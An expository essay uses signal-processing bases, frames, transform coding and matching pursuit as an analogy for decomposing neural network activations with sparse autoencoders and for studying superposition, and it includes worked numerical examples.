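# Frames and basis choice in signal processing as an analogy for decomposing neural network activations

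## Signals, bases and neural activations

Signal processing is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to analyse, compress, denoise and transmit recorded quantities such as sounds, images and radio waves. Much of it involves rewriting a recording as a sum of standard building blocks. The Fourier transform uses steady oscillations, and wavelet transforms use short pulses of various widths. Either sum gives back the same recording, so engineers treat the two descriptions as equally valid and choose between them according to the task. We will call this the permissive attitude.

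Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks compute by examining their internals, now apply the same mathematics to the numbers inside a network. They too rewrite a list of numbers as a sum of building blocks, and several different sums will usually work. Whether they can be as permissive as signal processing researchers about which sum to use depends on what the two cases have in common.

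### Signals, bases and coefficients

Here, a signal is a list of numbers, such as air pressure measured at successive instants, treated as a vector. Four samples are enough to illustrate the ideas in this section.

A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added together to build every signal in exactly one way. The scale factors are the signal's coefficients in that basis. Burrus (2019), in *Vector Space and Matrix Methods in Signal and System Theory*, describes a basis as having enough vectors and none extra. That makes it efficient but fragile, since losing a single coefficient makes exact reconstruction impossible.

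The most convenient bases are orthonormal, meaning that every vector has length one and every pair of vectors is orthogonal. Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries, is zero. An orthonormal basis makes a signal's coefficients easy to find. If the signal is x = c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + c₃e₃ + c₄e₄, taking the inner product of both sides with e₂ leaves only c₂ on the right, so c₂ is the inner product of x with e₂. *A Short Course on Frame Theory* (Morgenshtern and Bölcskei, 2011) gives the general version of this argument.

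An orthonormal basis also preserves energy, the sum of the squares of a signal's entries. Squaring a sum gives the squares of its terms plus cross terms, and here the cross terms are zero because they contain inner products between different basis vectors. The squared coefficients therefore add up to the same total as the squared samples (Parseval's theorem). A skewed basis does not preserve energy. One of Morgenshtern and Bölcskei's examples pairs (1, 0) with (1, 1)/√2. In that basis the signal (0, 1), which has energy 1, has coefficients −1 and √2, whose squares add up to 3. The basis still rebuilds the signal exactly and in only one way, but the coefficients no longer show how much energy each basis vector contributes.

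### Four samples in three bases

The sample basis consists of (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and its coefficients are the samples themselves.

The Fourier basis for four samples consists of the vectors (1, iᵏ, i²ᵏ, i³ᵏ)/2 for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3, where i is the square root of −1. For k = 0 this is the constant (1, 1, 1, 1)/2, and for k = 2 it is the fastest possible alternation, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The other two have complex entries and between them describe an oscillation that completes one cycle in four samples. (With complex entries, the inner product uses the complex conjugate of the basis vector, and energy is the sum of squared magnitudes.)

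The Haar basis, the simplest wavelet basis, compares blocks of samples. Its vectors are (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 for the overall level, (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 for the first half against the second, and (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 and (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 for the differences within each half. In *Wavelet Transforms versus Fourier Transforms*, Strang writes both the Fourier and the Haar basis as four-by-four matrices, without scaling the vectors to length one. His example signal (9, 1, 2, 0) then has Haar coefficients 3, 2, 4 and 1, whose squares sum to 30, while the squares of the signal's samples sum to 86. Scaling the vectors to length one changes the coefficients to 6, 4, 4√2 and √2, whose squares sum to 86, as they must for an orthonormal basis.

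Here are three signals of energy 1 in all three bases, with the number of nonzero coefficients in brackets.

| Signal | Sample basis | Fourier basis | Haar basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 (1) | ½, −½, ½, −½ (4) | ½, −½, 0, 1/√2 (3) |
| Alternation: (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | ½, −½, ½, −½ (4) | 0, 0, 1, 0 (1) | 0, 0, 1/√2, 1/√2 (2) |
| Step: (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | ½, ½, −½, −½ (4) | 0, (1−i)/2, 0, (1+i)/2 (2) | 0, 1, 0, 0 (1) |

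Every cell rebuilds its signal exactly. For the click in the Haar basis, the first two terms, ½(1, 1, 1, 1)/2 − ½(1, 1, −1, −1)/2, sum to (0, 0, ½, ½). Adding the last term, (0, 0, ½, −½), gives (0, 0, 1, 0).

The descriptions differ in how many blocks they need. A click lasts an instant, while Fourier vectors extend over the whole recording, so all four are needed to cancel one another everywhere except at the third sample. Strang counts this as the one real drawback of sines and cosines. The table does not show that one basis is better in general, because each signal in it is itself a member of the basis that describes it with a single coefficient. Different signals would have favored a different basis.

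Burrus also notes that multiplying a signal by a matrix can mean either describing the same signal in a new basis, as in every row of the table, or changing the signal while keeping the basis, as a filter does. Practical work often combines the two by transforming the signal, altering some coefficients and transforming back. For example, deleting the click's k = 2 Fourier coefficient produces a new signal, (−¼, ¼, ¾, ¼). This changes one number in the Fourier description and all four in the sample description, so an engineer who wants to remove fast oscillations has a good reason to work in the Fourier basis. That reason comes from the engineer's purpose, though, since all three bases describe the click equally well.

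### Activation vectors and features

A neural network computes in layers, each taking numbers from earlier ones and producing new numbers. An activation vector is the list that a layer produces for one input. Language models mostly have an architecture called the transformer, which splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, set out what one layer does to that vector, omitting a rescaling step:

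h′ = h + Attention(h)
h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) passes each token's vector separately through a bank of neurons. Both add their output to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total is called the residual stream, and every later component takes its input from this total. The residual stream is therefore already a sum of known terms, one from each contributing component, but researchers mostly want a sum whose terms show what the vector represents.

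The terms they look for are features, which are properties of the input that the network is thought to represent, such as a text being in French. The usual assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, and that the distance the activation vector extends along this direction gives the feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, support the assumption with the well-known result that subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives "queen". They also argue that directions suit the network's architecture, since a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step. Barez and colleagues list many counterexamples and regard the assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

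When a network represents features linearly, its activation vector has the same form as a signal: h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, where the coefficients are feature strengths and the building blocks are feature directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) abbreviates this to h = Wf. An engineer chooses the building blocks for a sound, but a network's feature directions result from training, and researchers have to infer them from the activations or the weights.

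### Superposition

If a layer had no more features than dimensions, the feature directions could form a basis, or part of one. Many researchers doubt that language model layers have so few features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions.

Elhage and colleagues showed that very small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When all the features were present most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent,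 it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Packing features together this way causes interference, because a readout along one direction also picks up some of the features in neighbouring directions. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because neighbouring features seldom occur together.

An example in Shi and colleagues' survey stores two on/off features in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. A decoder that takes positive values to mean the first feature and negative values to mean the second is wrong only when both are on, which happens for one input in 400 at p = 5 percent. The best linear decoder leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Whether h holds two usable features therefore depends on the decoder.

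Shi and colleagues define superposition as occurring when feature directions overlap and a single decoder recovers each feature to a stated accuracy. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features first prompted the idea, but they are not enough to establish it. If two features each align with one of two neurons and both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, although the directions are still orthogonal and no information is lost. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

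### Sparse autoencoders

A dictionary is a collection of building-block vectors, called atoms. It is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the space has dimensions, and a signal's coefficients are then no longer unique. Pooling the sample, Fourier and Haar vectors gives 11 distinct atoms in four dimensions (the constant vector occurs twice), and the click now has at least three exact descriptions, those in the first row of the table. Engineers often want this freedom to choose between descriptions. *Frame Theory for Signal Processing in Psychoacoustics* (2016) recommends frames, which are possibly overcomplete sets that represent every signal stably, partly because they let one choose coefficients that satisfy a further constraint.

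The most important constraint for neural networks is sparsity, the use of only a few nonzero coefficients. Training relies on small adjustments, which almost never change the number of nonzero coefficients, so the common substitute for that number is the L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The click's three descriptions all have energy 1, but their L1 norms are 1 in the sample basis, 2 in the Fourier basis and about 1.71 in the Haar basis, so an L1 penalty would favour the sample basis.

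A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns an overcomplete dictionary from activation vectors and computes sparse coefficients for them. In the form that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used, it has an encoder, a decoder and a loss:

z = ReLU(E(h − b) + a)
ĥ = Dz + b
loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … )

Here h is the activation vector and z is its list of nonnegative coefficients. The columns of the matrix D are the atoms, and ĥ is the reconstruction. Each entry of z, together with its atom, is called a latent. Training adjusts E, D and the offsets a and b to lower the average loss over many activation vectors. The first term of the loss is the squared reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Training usually also holds every atom at length one, because otherwise halving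 all the coefficients and doubling all the atoms would lower the penalty without making z any sparser. Barez and colleagues describe how the penalty also pushes coefficients below their proper size, even when a feature is clearly present. A common variant therefore keeps only the k largest entries of z, sets the rest to zero and trains on reconstruction error alone.

Bricken and colleagues applied their SAE to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 atoms in most detail. Unlike the bases above, these dictionaries reconstruct activation vectors only approximately. Their atoms are also learned in training rather than defined by a formula, so a second run on the same activations can produce a somewhat different dictionary.

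### Activation vectors have readers

The SAE loss refers only to h, not to what the rest of the network does with it. Bricken and colleagues point this out and consider it an advantage, because the effects on later layers can then serve as an independent check on the latents. During training, an SAE therefore handles an activation vector in isolation, much as a Fourier transform handles a sound file.

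But an activation vector h is an intermediate result, which later layers turn into the network's output using fixed weights. A decomposition of h can therefore be wrong in a way that the Haar basis cannot, because its atoms might reconstruct h accurately and sparsely while the later layers respond to quite different combinations of h's entries. Bricken and colleagues had a related worry that stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, which run a long search for the best coefficients of each vector, might recover features that the network itself cannot access. So they chose an encoder about as powerful as one of the network's own MLP layers. This already departs from the permissive attitude, because it lets the network's abilities limit which descriptions count.

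They stayed agnostic about whether features are in some sense what a model is made of or only a "convenient post-hoc description", though they took the recurrence of similar features in different models as a hint that features exist beyond any single model. Shi and colleagues help make the question more exact by grading claims about features on six levels. These include recovering a feature's direction from activations, replacing h by its reconstruction without changing the model's behaviour, and changing that behaviour by intervening on the feature. Recovering a direction does not establish the other levels, since it can leave open how the network uses that direction.

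A recorded sound studied on its own does not determine which basis to use. For an activation vector, it is an open question how much the downstream computation narrows that choice. The computation might single out individual directions, or it might only rule out some descriptions and leave many possible. The answer could also vary within one network, since some layers have a privileged basis, meaning one that the computation treats differently from rotated versions of it, and others have none.

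## How signal processing chooses a basis for a purpose

On the permissive view, no orthonormal basis is a more correct description of a signal than any other, because all of them reconstruct it exactly. The only reason to prefer one is that it makes some task easier. MathWorks takes this view for granted in its documentation for the engineering program MATLAB. It notes that each basis in a large family of wavelet bases preserves energy and reconstructs the signal exactly, then selects among them with a numerical criterion. Mallat (2008), in *A Wavelet Tour of Signal Processing*, calls the search for one ideal sparse transform for all signals "a hopeless quest".

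### Locating events in time and frequency

In *Theory of communication. Part 1*, Gabor (1946) objected to the two ways of describing a signal then in use. A list of samples describes it at exact instants, and a Fourier expansion describes it as a sum of endless waves of exact frequency. He argued that everyday experience, especially hearing, calls for a description in terms of both time and frequency. Someone listening to a tune, for example, hears which notes occur and when.

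No building block can be exactly localised in both time and frequency. For a real pulse x(t) of energy 1 that is centred on time zero and dies away at large times, the spread in time, σₜ, is the square root of ∫t²x² dt. Differentiating an oscillation multiplies its amplitude by its angular frequency, so by Parseval's theorem the pulse's spread in angular frequency, σ_ω, is the square root of ∫(x′)² dt. Integration by parts gives ∫t x x′ dt = −½, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the square of this integral is at most σₜ²σ_ω². Hence σₜσ_ω ≥ ½ or, with frequency f in cycles per second, σₜσ_f ≥ 1/(4π). Only a Gaussian (bell-shaped) pulse reaches the bound. Multiplying the pulse by an oscillation moves its frequencies to a new centre but does not change the limit. According to the website Information Philosopher, Gabor used a wider measure of spread, wrote the smallest possible cell as ΔfΔt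 = ½, and suggested treating it as one unit of information.

The time-frequency uncertainty bound lets engineers trade time resolution for frequency resolution. Fourier vectors have perfect frequency resolution and no time resolution. The short-time Fourier transform slides a fixed window along the signal and takes the Fourier transform of each windowed piece. It usually produces more coefficients than there are samples, so it is overcomplete. Because the window is fixed, the resolution is the same at all frequencies. A Gaussian window with a σₜ of 10 milliseconds has a σ_f of about 8 hertz, which is too coarse to separate the lowest notes of a piano, which lie a few hertz apart. A longer window would improve the frequency resolution but blur the start of a drum beat.

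*Fourier, Gabor, Morlet or Wigner (2021)* explains that wavelets resolve frequency finely and time coarsely at low frequencies, and the reverse at high frequencies. Suppose a Gaussian-windowed wavelet at 100 hertz has a σ_f of 10 hertz and a σₜ of 8 milliseconds. Compressed to 1,600 hertz, it has a σ_f of 160 hertz and a σₜ of half a millisecond. This suits music, because neighbouring semitones differ in frequency by about 6 percent at any pitch. It works very badly for separating two high tones 3 hertz apart, so an engineer would go back to long windows for those.

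### Compression

Transform coding is the standard way to compress sound and images. The encoder transforms the signal, rounds the coefficients, and stores the rounded values in a code that uses few bits for common values. Only the rounding loses information. The transform helps by concentrating the signal's energy in a few coefficients, so most of the others round to zero.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.95. Their covariance matrix, which lists the average product of every pair of entries, is [1, 0.95; 0.95, 1]. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, and its eigenvalues, 1.95 and 0.05, are the variances of the coefficients in that basis. Dropping the second coefficient loses 2.5 percent of the average energy, while dropping one of the pixels would lose half. The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix form the Karhunen–Loève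 basis. *Data Compression and Harmonic Analysis* (Donoho, Vetterli and colleagues, 1998) gives the coding gain of this basis, for Gaussian signals and fine rounding, as the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues divided by their geometric mean. Here that is 1/0.312, or about 3.2. Each extra bit cuts the squared error by a factor of four, so the gain is equivalent to about 0.84 bits per pixel.

Even so, few compression formats use the Karhunen–Loève basis. It depends on the data, so the encoder has to send the receiver either the covariance or the basis itself, and for this reason *Graph Transform Optimization with Application to Image Compression (2017)* calls it impractical in most circumstances. It also lacks a fast algorithm in general. JPEG instead uses the discrete cosine transform, a fixed basis of cosines that approximates the Karhunen–Loève basis when each sample is a noisy copy of the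 one before (a first-order Markov signal) and the correlation is high. Donoho and colleagues add that, for a given amount of computation, the cosine transform can outperform the Karhunen–Loève basis.

JPEG cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which lets the coder adapt to each block, and writes each block as a weighted sum of products of horizontal and vertical cosines. Cosines suit a short block better than Fourier vectors because the Fourier transform treats the block as if it repeated, which creates an artificial jump wherever the two ends differ. The encoder rounds the coefficients with small steps at low frequencies and large steps at high ones, which the standard's designers chose to match human vision. It reads the rounded coefficients in a zigzag from low to high frequency, replaces runs of zeros with their lengths, and marks the point after which only zeros remain.

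Cosines represent smooth areas well and edges badly, since an edge inside a block needs many frequencies. A wavelet coefficient is large only when its small patch of the image contains a sharp change, so an edge affects a few coefficients at each scale and leaves the rest near zero. In Mallat's example, a coder keeps one in sixteen coefficients of a 256 by 256 pixel image, either the coarsest 4,096 or the largest 4,096. By Parseval's theorem, the squared error equals the energy of the dropped coefficients, so keeping the largest is always at least as accurate, although the encoder must also record which ones it kept. JPEG 2000 starts from the same array of pixels as JPEG but uses wavelets, both because they represent edges with few large coefficients and because they overlap across the image and leave no visible seams between blocks at low bit rates.

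### Removing noise

Suppose every sample contains independent Gaussian noise of equal strength. Changing from one orthonormal basis to another is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and leaves the statistics of this noise unchanged. The noise therefore stays spread over all the coefficients in every such basis, while the signal may be concentrated in a few. Thresholding sets the small coefficients to zero, keeps the large ones and transforms back. For N samples with noise of standard deviation σ, a common threshold is σ√(2 ln N), roughly the largest coefficient that noise alone would produce. For 1,024 samples, this is about 3.7σ.

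Take the clean signal (5, 5, −5, −5) and add the noise (1, −1, 0, 1), whose energy is 3. The Haar coefficients of the noisy signal (6, 4, −5, −4) are 0.5, 9.5, 1.41 and −0.71. Setting coefficients with magnitude below 2 to zero leaves only 9.5, which reconstructs (4.75, 4.75, −4.75, −4.75) with an error energy of 0.25. In the Fourier basis, the same threshold keeps two coefficients, and the noise in them gives an error of 2.5. In the sample basis, every entry exceeds the threshold, so the error remains 3. Haar gives the smallest error here because the clean signal, like the step in the earlier four-sample table, is a multiple of one Haar vector.

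### Searching a library of bases

An engineer who does not know which basis suits a signal can use an algorithm to search for one. *Entropy-Based Algorithms for Best Basis Selection* (Coifman and Wickerhauser, 1992) describes the best orthogonal basis method, which searches a library of bases organized as a tree. One such library consists of wavelet packets. In the Haar version, the first step replaces each pair of samples (a, b) with the sum (a + b)/√2 and the difference (a − b)/√2, and puts the sums in one list and the differences in another. The ordinary Haar transform then splits only the sums again in the same way. With wavelet packets, either list can be split again or left alone, and so can each list that results.

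Four samples have five such bases. One is the samples themselves, and the other four come from keeping or splitting each of the two lists. If a tree contains A bases, a tree with one more level of splitting contains 1 + A², because the new root can either stay whole or split into two halves, each with its own independent choice of A bases. Eight samples therefore have 26 bases, and 1,024 samples have more than 2⁵¹², too many to try one by one.

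The search is fast because Coifman and Wickerhauser require the cost to be additive, meaning that the cost of a list is a sum over its coefficients, with zero coefficients adding nothing. Their main choice of cost is entropy, the sum of −p ln p over all the coefficients, where p is the share of the total energy in each coefficient. It is 0 when a single coefficient holds all the energy and ln N when N coefficients share it equally. The algorithm computes the coefficients and cost of every node in the tree. Starting from the bottom, it compares each parent's cost with the sum of the lowest costs found for its two children, and keeps the option with the lower cost. This gives the true minimum because any basis other than the undivided parent combines one basis for each child, and additivity means that minimizing each child's cost separately also minimizes their sum. For N samples, computing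 all the wavelet-packet coefficients takes on the order of N log N operations, and the search takes only about N more.

Here is the search on the signal (10, 3, 3, 3), under entropy and under the L1 norm, which is also additive.

| Node | Coefficients | Entropy cost | L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 10, 3, 3, 3 | 0.751 | 19 |
| Sums, kept | 9.19, 4.24 | 0.548 | 13.44 |
| Sums, split | 9.5, 3.5 | 0.468 | 13 |
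| Differences, kept | 4.95, 0 | 0.317 | 4.95 |
| Differences, split | 3.5, 3.5 | 0.451 | 7 |

Entropy and the L1 norm both favour splitting the sums and keeping the differences, which gives the Haar basis. They give different results at the root, where the search compares the Haar basis with the samples. The Haar basis has an entropy of 0.468 + 0.317 = 0.785, more than the 0.751 of the samples, so a search using entropy returns the sample basis. Its L1 norm is 17.95, less than the 19 of the samples, so a search using the L1 norm returns the Haar basis. The sample basis has the lower entropy because one number holds 79 percent of the energy, but the higher L1 norm because of the three smaller numbers that remain.

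Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001), in *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, searched for the best basis for a synthetic signal made of steady tones, tones of changing pitch and clicks. With Coifman and Wickerhauser's entropy as the criterion, the search returned sinusoids lasting the whole recording, which hid all the changes over time. With the L1 norm, it returned a basis that varied over time and brought out some of the structure. Saito and Coifman (1995), in *Local Discriminant Bases and Their Applications*, wanted to classify signals, so they replaced entropy with a measure of how well a basis separates the classes.

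The obvious description of (10, 3, 3, 3) is a constant level of 3 plus a click of 7 at the first sample, but neither answer matches it. No orthonormal basis can contain both the constant vector and the click, because they are not orthogonal. Chen and colleagues found this limitation in the best-basis method too, and it is one reason to use overcomplete dictionaries.

### Does a basis fit the signals or the purpose?

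Engineers say that cosines fit smooth images and wavelets fit images with edges, which sounds like a claim about the images. A survey by Donoho and colleagues describes two extreme views of why such bases work so well in compression. On the maximalist view, sinusoids and wavelets are optimal for representing some kinds of random signal. On the minimalist view, committees chose them for the compression standards because they had fast algorithms and were well studied, and they have no deeper connection to the data. The survey is meant to encourage the maximalists.

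The Karhunen–Loève basis is the maximalists' best example because the signals, rather than an engineer, seem to determine it. Its vectors follow from the covariance of the signals, apart from their signs and any ties between eigenvalues. For every K, the first K vectors capture at least as much average energy as any other K orthonormal vectors. *Matched Generators for the Karhunen–Loève Transform* (Thornton, 2026) reviews how some classical bases arise as special cases. The Karhunen–Loève basis is the Fourier basis if the covariance stays the same when the signals shift in time, and the basis of the Mellin transform, whose functions oscillate evenly in the logarithm of time, if the covariance is unaffected by changes of scale.

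But the theorem assumes a purpose. It measures error by the mean square and requires the coder to keep the same K coefficients for every signal. It also applies to a collection of signals. For a single signal, as Coifman and Wickerhauser remark, the method becomes trivial, because the covariance of one vector singles out only that vector. The choice of which signals to group together therefore influences the basis.

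Covariance also misses structure that a coder can use. Donoho and colleagues consider a random signal with a single spike of random height at a random position. Every position is equally likely and no two samples are ever nonzero together, so the covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Every orthonormal basis is then a Karhunen–Loève basis, including the Fourier basis, in which all of a spike's coefficients are nonzero. With 1,024 samples and 30 bits, a coder can record the position in 10 bits and use the other 20 for the height. A coder that divides its bits evenly among the coefficients, as the covariance would suggest, has about 0.03 bits for each. *Towards Optimality in Transform Coding (2012)* reports a more general result by Effros, Feng and Zeger. When the same signals have several Karhunen–Loève bases, the ratio between the best and worst compression gains can be arbitrarily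 large.

Donoho and colleagues' second example, which they credit to Yves Meyer, has no tied eigenvalues. The signal is a ramp that equals t until a random time τ between 0 and 1, and t − 1 afterwards, so it rises steadily with one sudden drop. Its covariance is min(s, t) − st. A Brownian bridge, a jagged random curve pinned to zero at both ends, has the same covariance, so both have the same Karhunen–Loève basis of sines. For the bridge, which is Gaussian, sines are close to the best possible choice. But describing a typical ramp with 1 percent error takes tens of thousands of sine coefficients, compared with a few dozen wavelet coefficients.

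Whether a basis fits a class of signals is a matter of fact once the signals and the measure of fit are settled. Engineers can still choose a basis to suit their purpose, but some signals leave much less room for choice than others. For the ramps, it is hard to think of a reasonable measure of economy by which sines would do better than wavelets, so the engineer's purpose makes little difference. The sine expansion is still correct, since it converges to every ramp.

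Principal component analysis is the Karhunen–Loève method applied to a finite sample. When applied to activation vectors, it uses only their covariance, so it could miss sparse features just as it misses spikes. An SAE can pick up structure that covariance doesn't capture because its loss also rewards sparsity, but its dictionary depends on that loss as well as on the activations.

The number τ describes each ramp even more briefly than wavelets do. It is a better candidate for the right description than any basis, because the process that produced the signal started from τ. An engineer can justify that choice only by knowing where the signal came from, since the sine and wavelet coefficients reconstruct the ramp equally well.

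## Overcomplete frames and the rules for choosing coefficients

An overcomplete dictionary can represent (10, 3, 3, 3) as a constant level plus a click, which no orthonormal basis can do. Pooling the four sample vectors with the four Haar vectors gives a dictionary of eight atoms, in which the signal is 6 times the constant vector (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 plus 7 times the click (1, 0, 0, 0). The sample vectors alone also reproduce the signal exactly, as do the Haar vectors alone and infinitely many other combinations of the eight atoms. An engineer therefore needs a rule for choosing the short description.

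### The two frame bounds

A set of vectors g₁, g₂, … is a frame if there are two positive, finite numbers A and B such that every signal x satisfies

A‖x‖² ≤ ⟨x, g₁⟩² + ⟨x, g₂⟩² + … ≤ B‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the signal's energy and ⟨x, g⟩ is an inner product. Morgenshtern and Bölcskei explain the lower bound by applying it to the difference between two signals. If the signals differ, their lists of inner products must differ by at least a proportional amount, so the list determines the signal. The upper bound prevents a small change in the signal from causing a huge change in the list. For an orthonormal basis, Parseval's theorem gives A = B = 1.

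Any finite set of vectors that can build every signal in a finite-dimensional space is a frame, so in practice the ratio of the bounds matters more than their existence. One of Morgenshtern and Bölcskei's examples consists of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The squared inner products add up to 1 for the signal (1, 1)/√2 and to 3 for (1, −1)/√2. These are the smallest and largest sums for signals of energy 1, so the bounds are A = 1 and B = 3. A frame with A = B is called tight.

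Duffin and Schaeffer (1952) introduced frames in *A class of nonharmonic Fourier series* to study sums of oscillations whose frequencies are not whole multiples of a single base frequency. Daubechies, Grossmann and Meyer (1986), in *Painless nonorthogonal expansions*, knew of no other use for frames. They wanted to store a continuous signal as a table of inner products and objected to two common orthonormal ways of doing so. With orthogonal polynomials, a brief change in the signal alters the whole table. Using a Fourier basis on each of many equal time intervals keeps such changes local but creates artificial jumps, as also happens when an image is divided into blocks.

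They instead built frames from copies of a single pulse, either shifted in time and frequency or shifted and stretched. Whether the copies form a frame depends on their spacing. If Gaussian pulses sit on a grid whose time spacing multiplied by its frequency spacing, in cycles, equals one, their sums can approximate any signal as closely as one likes, but the lower bound A is zero. Very different signals can then have almost the same inner products with the pulses, so recovering a signal from its inner products is unstable. A similar grid with twice the density gives a frame.

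### Three vectors in the plane

A small tight frame shows where the freedom in the coefficients comes from. It consists of three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

g₁ = (0, 1), g₂ = (−√3/2, −1/2), g₃ = (√3/2, −1/2)

For the signal x = g₁, the inner products with the three vectors are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Using these directly as coefficients gives g₁ − ½(g₂ + g₃), which is 1.5g₁ because g₂ + g₃ = −g₁. This is too large by a factor of A = 3/2, as it is for every signal in this frame. Dividing the inner products by 3/2 gives the coefficients (2/3, −1/3, −1/3), which rebuild x exactly.

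The three vectors add up to zero, so adding the same constant to all three coefficients leaves the signal x unchanged. Every set of coefficients that exactly reproduces x has the form (2/3 + t, −1/3 + t, −1/3 + t) for some number t.

| t | Coefficients | Nonzero coefficients | Sum of absolute values | Energy of the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 3 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
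| −2/3 | 0, −1, −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A dual frame is a second set of vectors d₁, d₂, … that rebuilds every signal from its inner products with the first set, so that x = ⟨x, g₁⟩d₁ + ⟨x, g₂⟩d₂ + … . The two sets can swap roles, so ⟨x, d₁⟩, ⟨x, d₂⟩ and so on are valid coefficients for building x from the original atoms. A basis has exactly one dual, but an overcomplete frame has infinitely many. The standard choice is the canonical dual, dₖ = S⁻¹gₖ, where S = g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … . For a tight frame, S is A times the identity matrix, so the canonical dual is gₖ/A. Daubechies and colleagues called such expansions painless because they avoid inverting a large matrix.

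In the three-vector frame, the canonical dual vectors are dₖ = (2/3)gₖ. Adding the same vector m to each gives another dual, because the inner products ⟨x, gₖ⟩ always sum to zero, which cancels the extra terms.

### Why engineers want redundancy

Suppose that transmission or rounding adds independent noise of variance σ² to every inner product. With an orthonormal basis of the plane, the reconstruction has an expected error energy of 2σ². With the three-vector frame and its canonical dual, each of the three noise terms multiplies a vector of length 2/3, so the expected error energy is 3 × (4/9)σ² = (4/3)σ². The part of the noise that shifts all three coefficients equally disappears in the reconstruction. This reduction applies only to noise added to the coefficients, since noise already in the signal is reconstructed with it. The frame also requires storing three numbers instead of two, which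 makes redundancy unattractive for compression.

With an overcomplete frame, unlike a basis, an engineer can also recover a signal after losing a coefficient. If the first inner product is missing, the engineer can choose m = −(2/3)g₁, which makes d₁ zero, and rebuild every signal exactly from the other two. The expected error from noise, however, doubles to (8/3)σ². Morgenshtern and Bölcskei add that engineers can choose the dual to get reconstruction functions that are smooth or fast to compute.

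Another reason to use an overcomplete frame is that a wavelet basis can describe the same event differently depending on when it happens. The step (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 is a single Haar vector, but if it moves one sample later and wraps around, it becomes (−1, 1, 1, −1)/2 and needs two Haar coefficients. For a signal of 1,024 samples, an ordinary wavelet basis contains only eight wavelets of width 128, placed 128 samples apart. Chen and colleagues discuss the stationary wavelet dictionary, which includes every shift of each wavelet, 1,024 at each width, so one of them always lines up with a feature of the signal.

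### Least energy

The method of frames picks the exact description whose coefficients have the least energy. For the signal g₁, the energy is 2/3 + 3t², which is smallest at t = 0, where the coefficients are (2/3, −1/3, −1/3). In general, the least-energy coefficients are the signal's inner products with the canonical dual frame. Any other exact description equals this one plus a nonzero list of coefficients that produces the zero signal. Every such list is orthogonal to the least-energy coefficients, so adding it increases the energy.

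This rule takes little computation, but it spreads a signal over many atoms. The sample and Haar bases together form a tight frame with A = 2, so the method of frames sets each atom's coefficient to half its inner product with the signal. For the signal (10, 3, 3, 3), the coefficients are 5, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 on the samples and 4.75, 1.75, 2.47 and 0 on the Haar vectors. Seven of these are nonzero, though two atoms are enough to represent the signal. Chen and colleagues saw the same spreading with a synthetic signal made of one wavelet-packet atom, which the method of frames represented with many.

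Using a different dual would not solve this. Every dual gives a linear rule, meaning that the coefficients of a sum of signals are the sums of their coefficients. If a linear rule described each of g₁, g₂ and g₃ by a single coefficient of 1 on its own atom, it would have to give their sum the coefficients (1, 1, 1). But their sum is the zero signal, and every linear rule gives the zero signal three zeros. A rule that finds short descriptions therefore has to be nonlinear.

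### Greedy selection

Matching pursuit, introduced by Mallat and Zhang, builds a description one atom at a time. At each step it computes the inner product of every atom with the residual, the part of the signal not yet described. It adds the atom whose inner product is largest in magnitude, uses that inner product as the coefficient, and subtracts the scaled atom from the residual. For the signal g₁, it finishes in one step with coefficients (1, 0, 0).

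For (10, 3, 3, 3) in the combined sample and Haar dictionary, the click has an inner product of 10 and the constant vector has 9.5, so matching pursuit starts with 10 times the click. This leaves (0, 3, 3, 3), from which it takes 4.5 times the constant vector, leaving (−2.25, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). The first coefficient was too large, so the next step returns to the click and adds −2.25. As the steps continue, the click's coefficient falls from 10 to 7.75 to 7.19, approaching 7, and the constant vector's rises from 4.5 to 5.63 to 5.91, approaching 6. Each step after the first halves the residual, so it never reaches zero in a finite number of steps.

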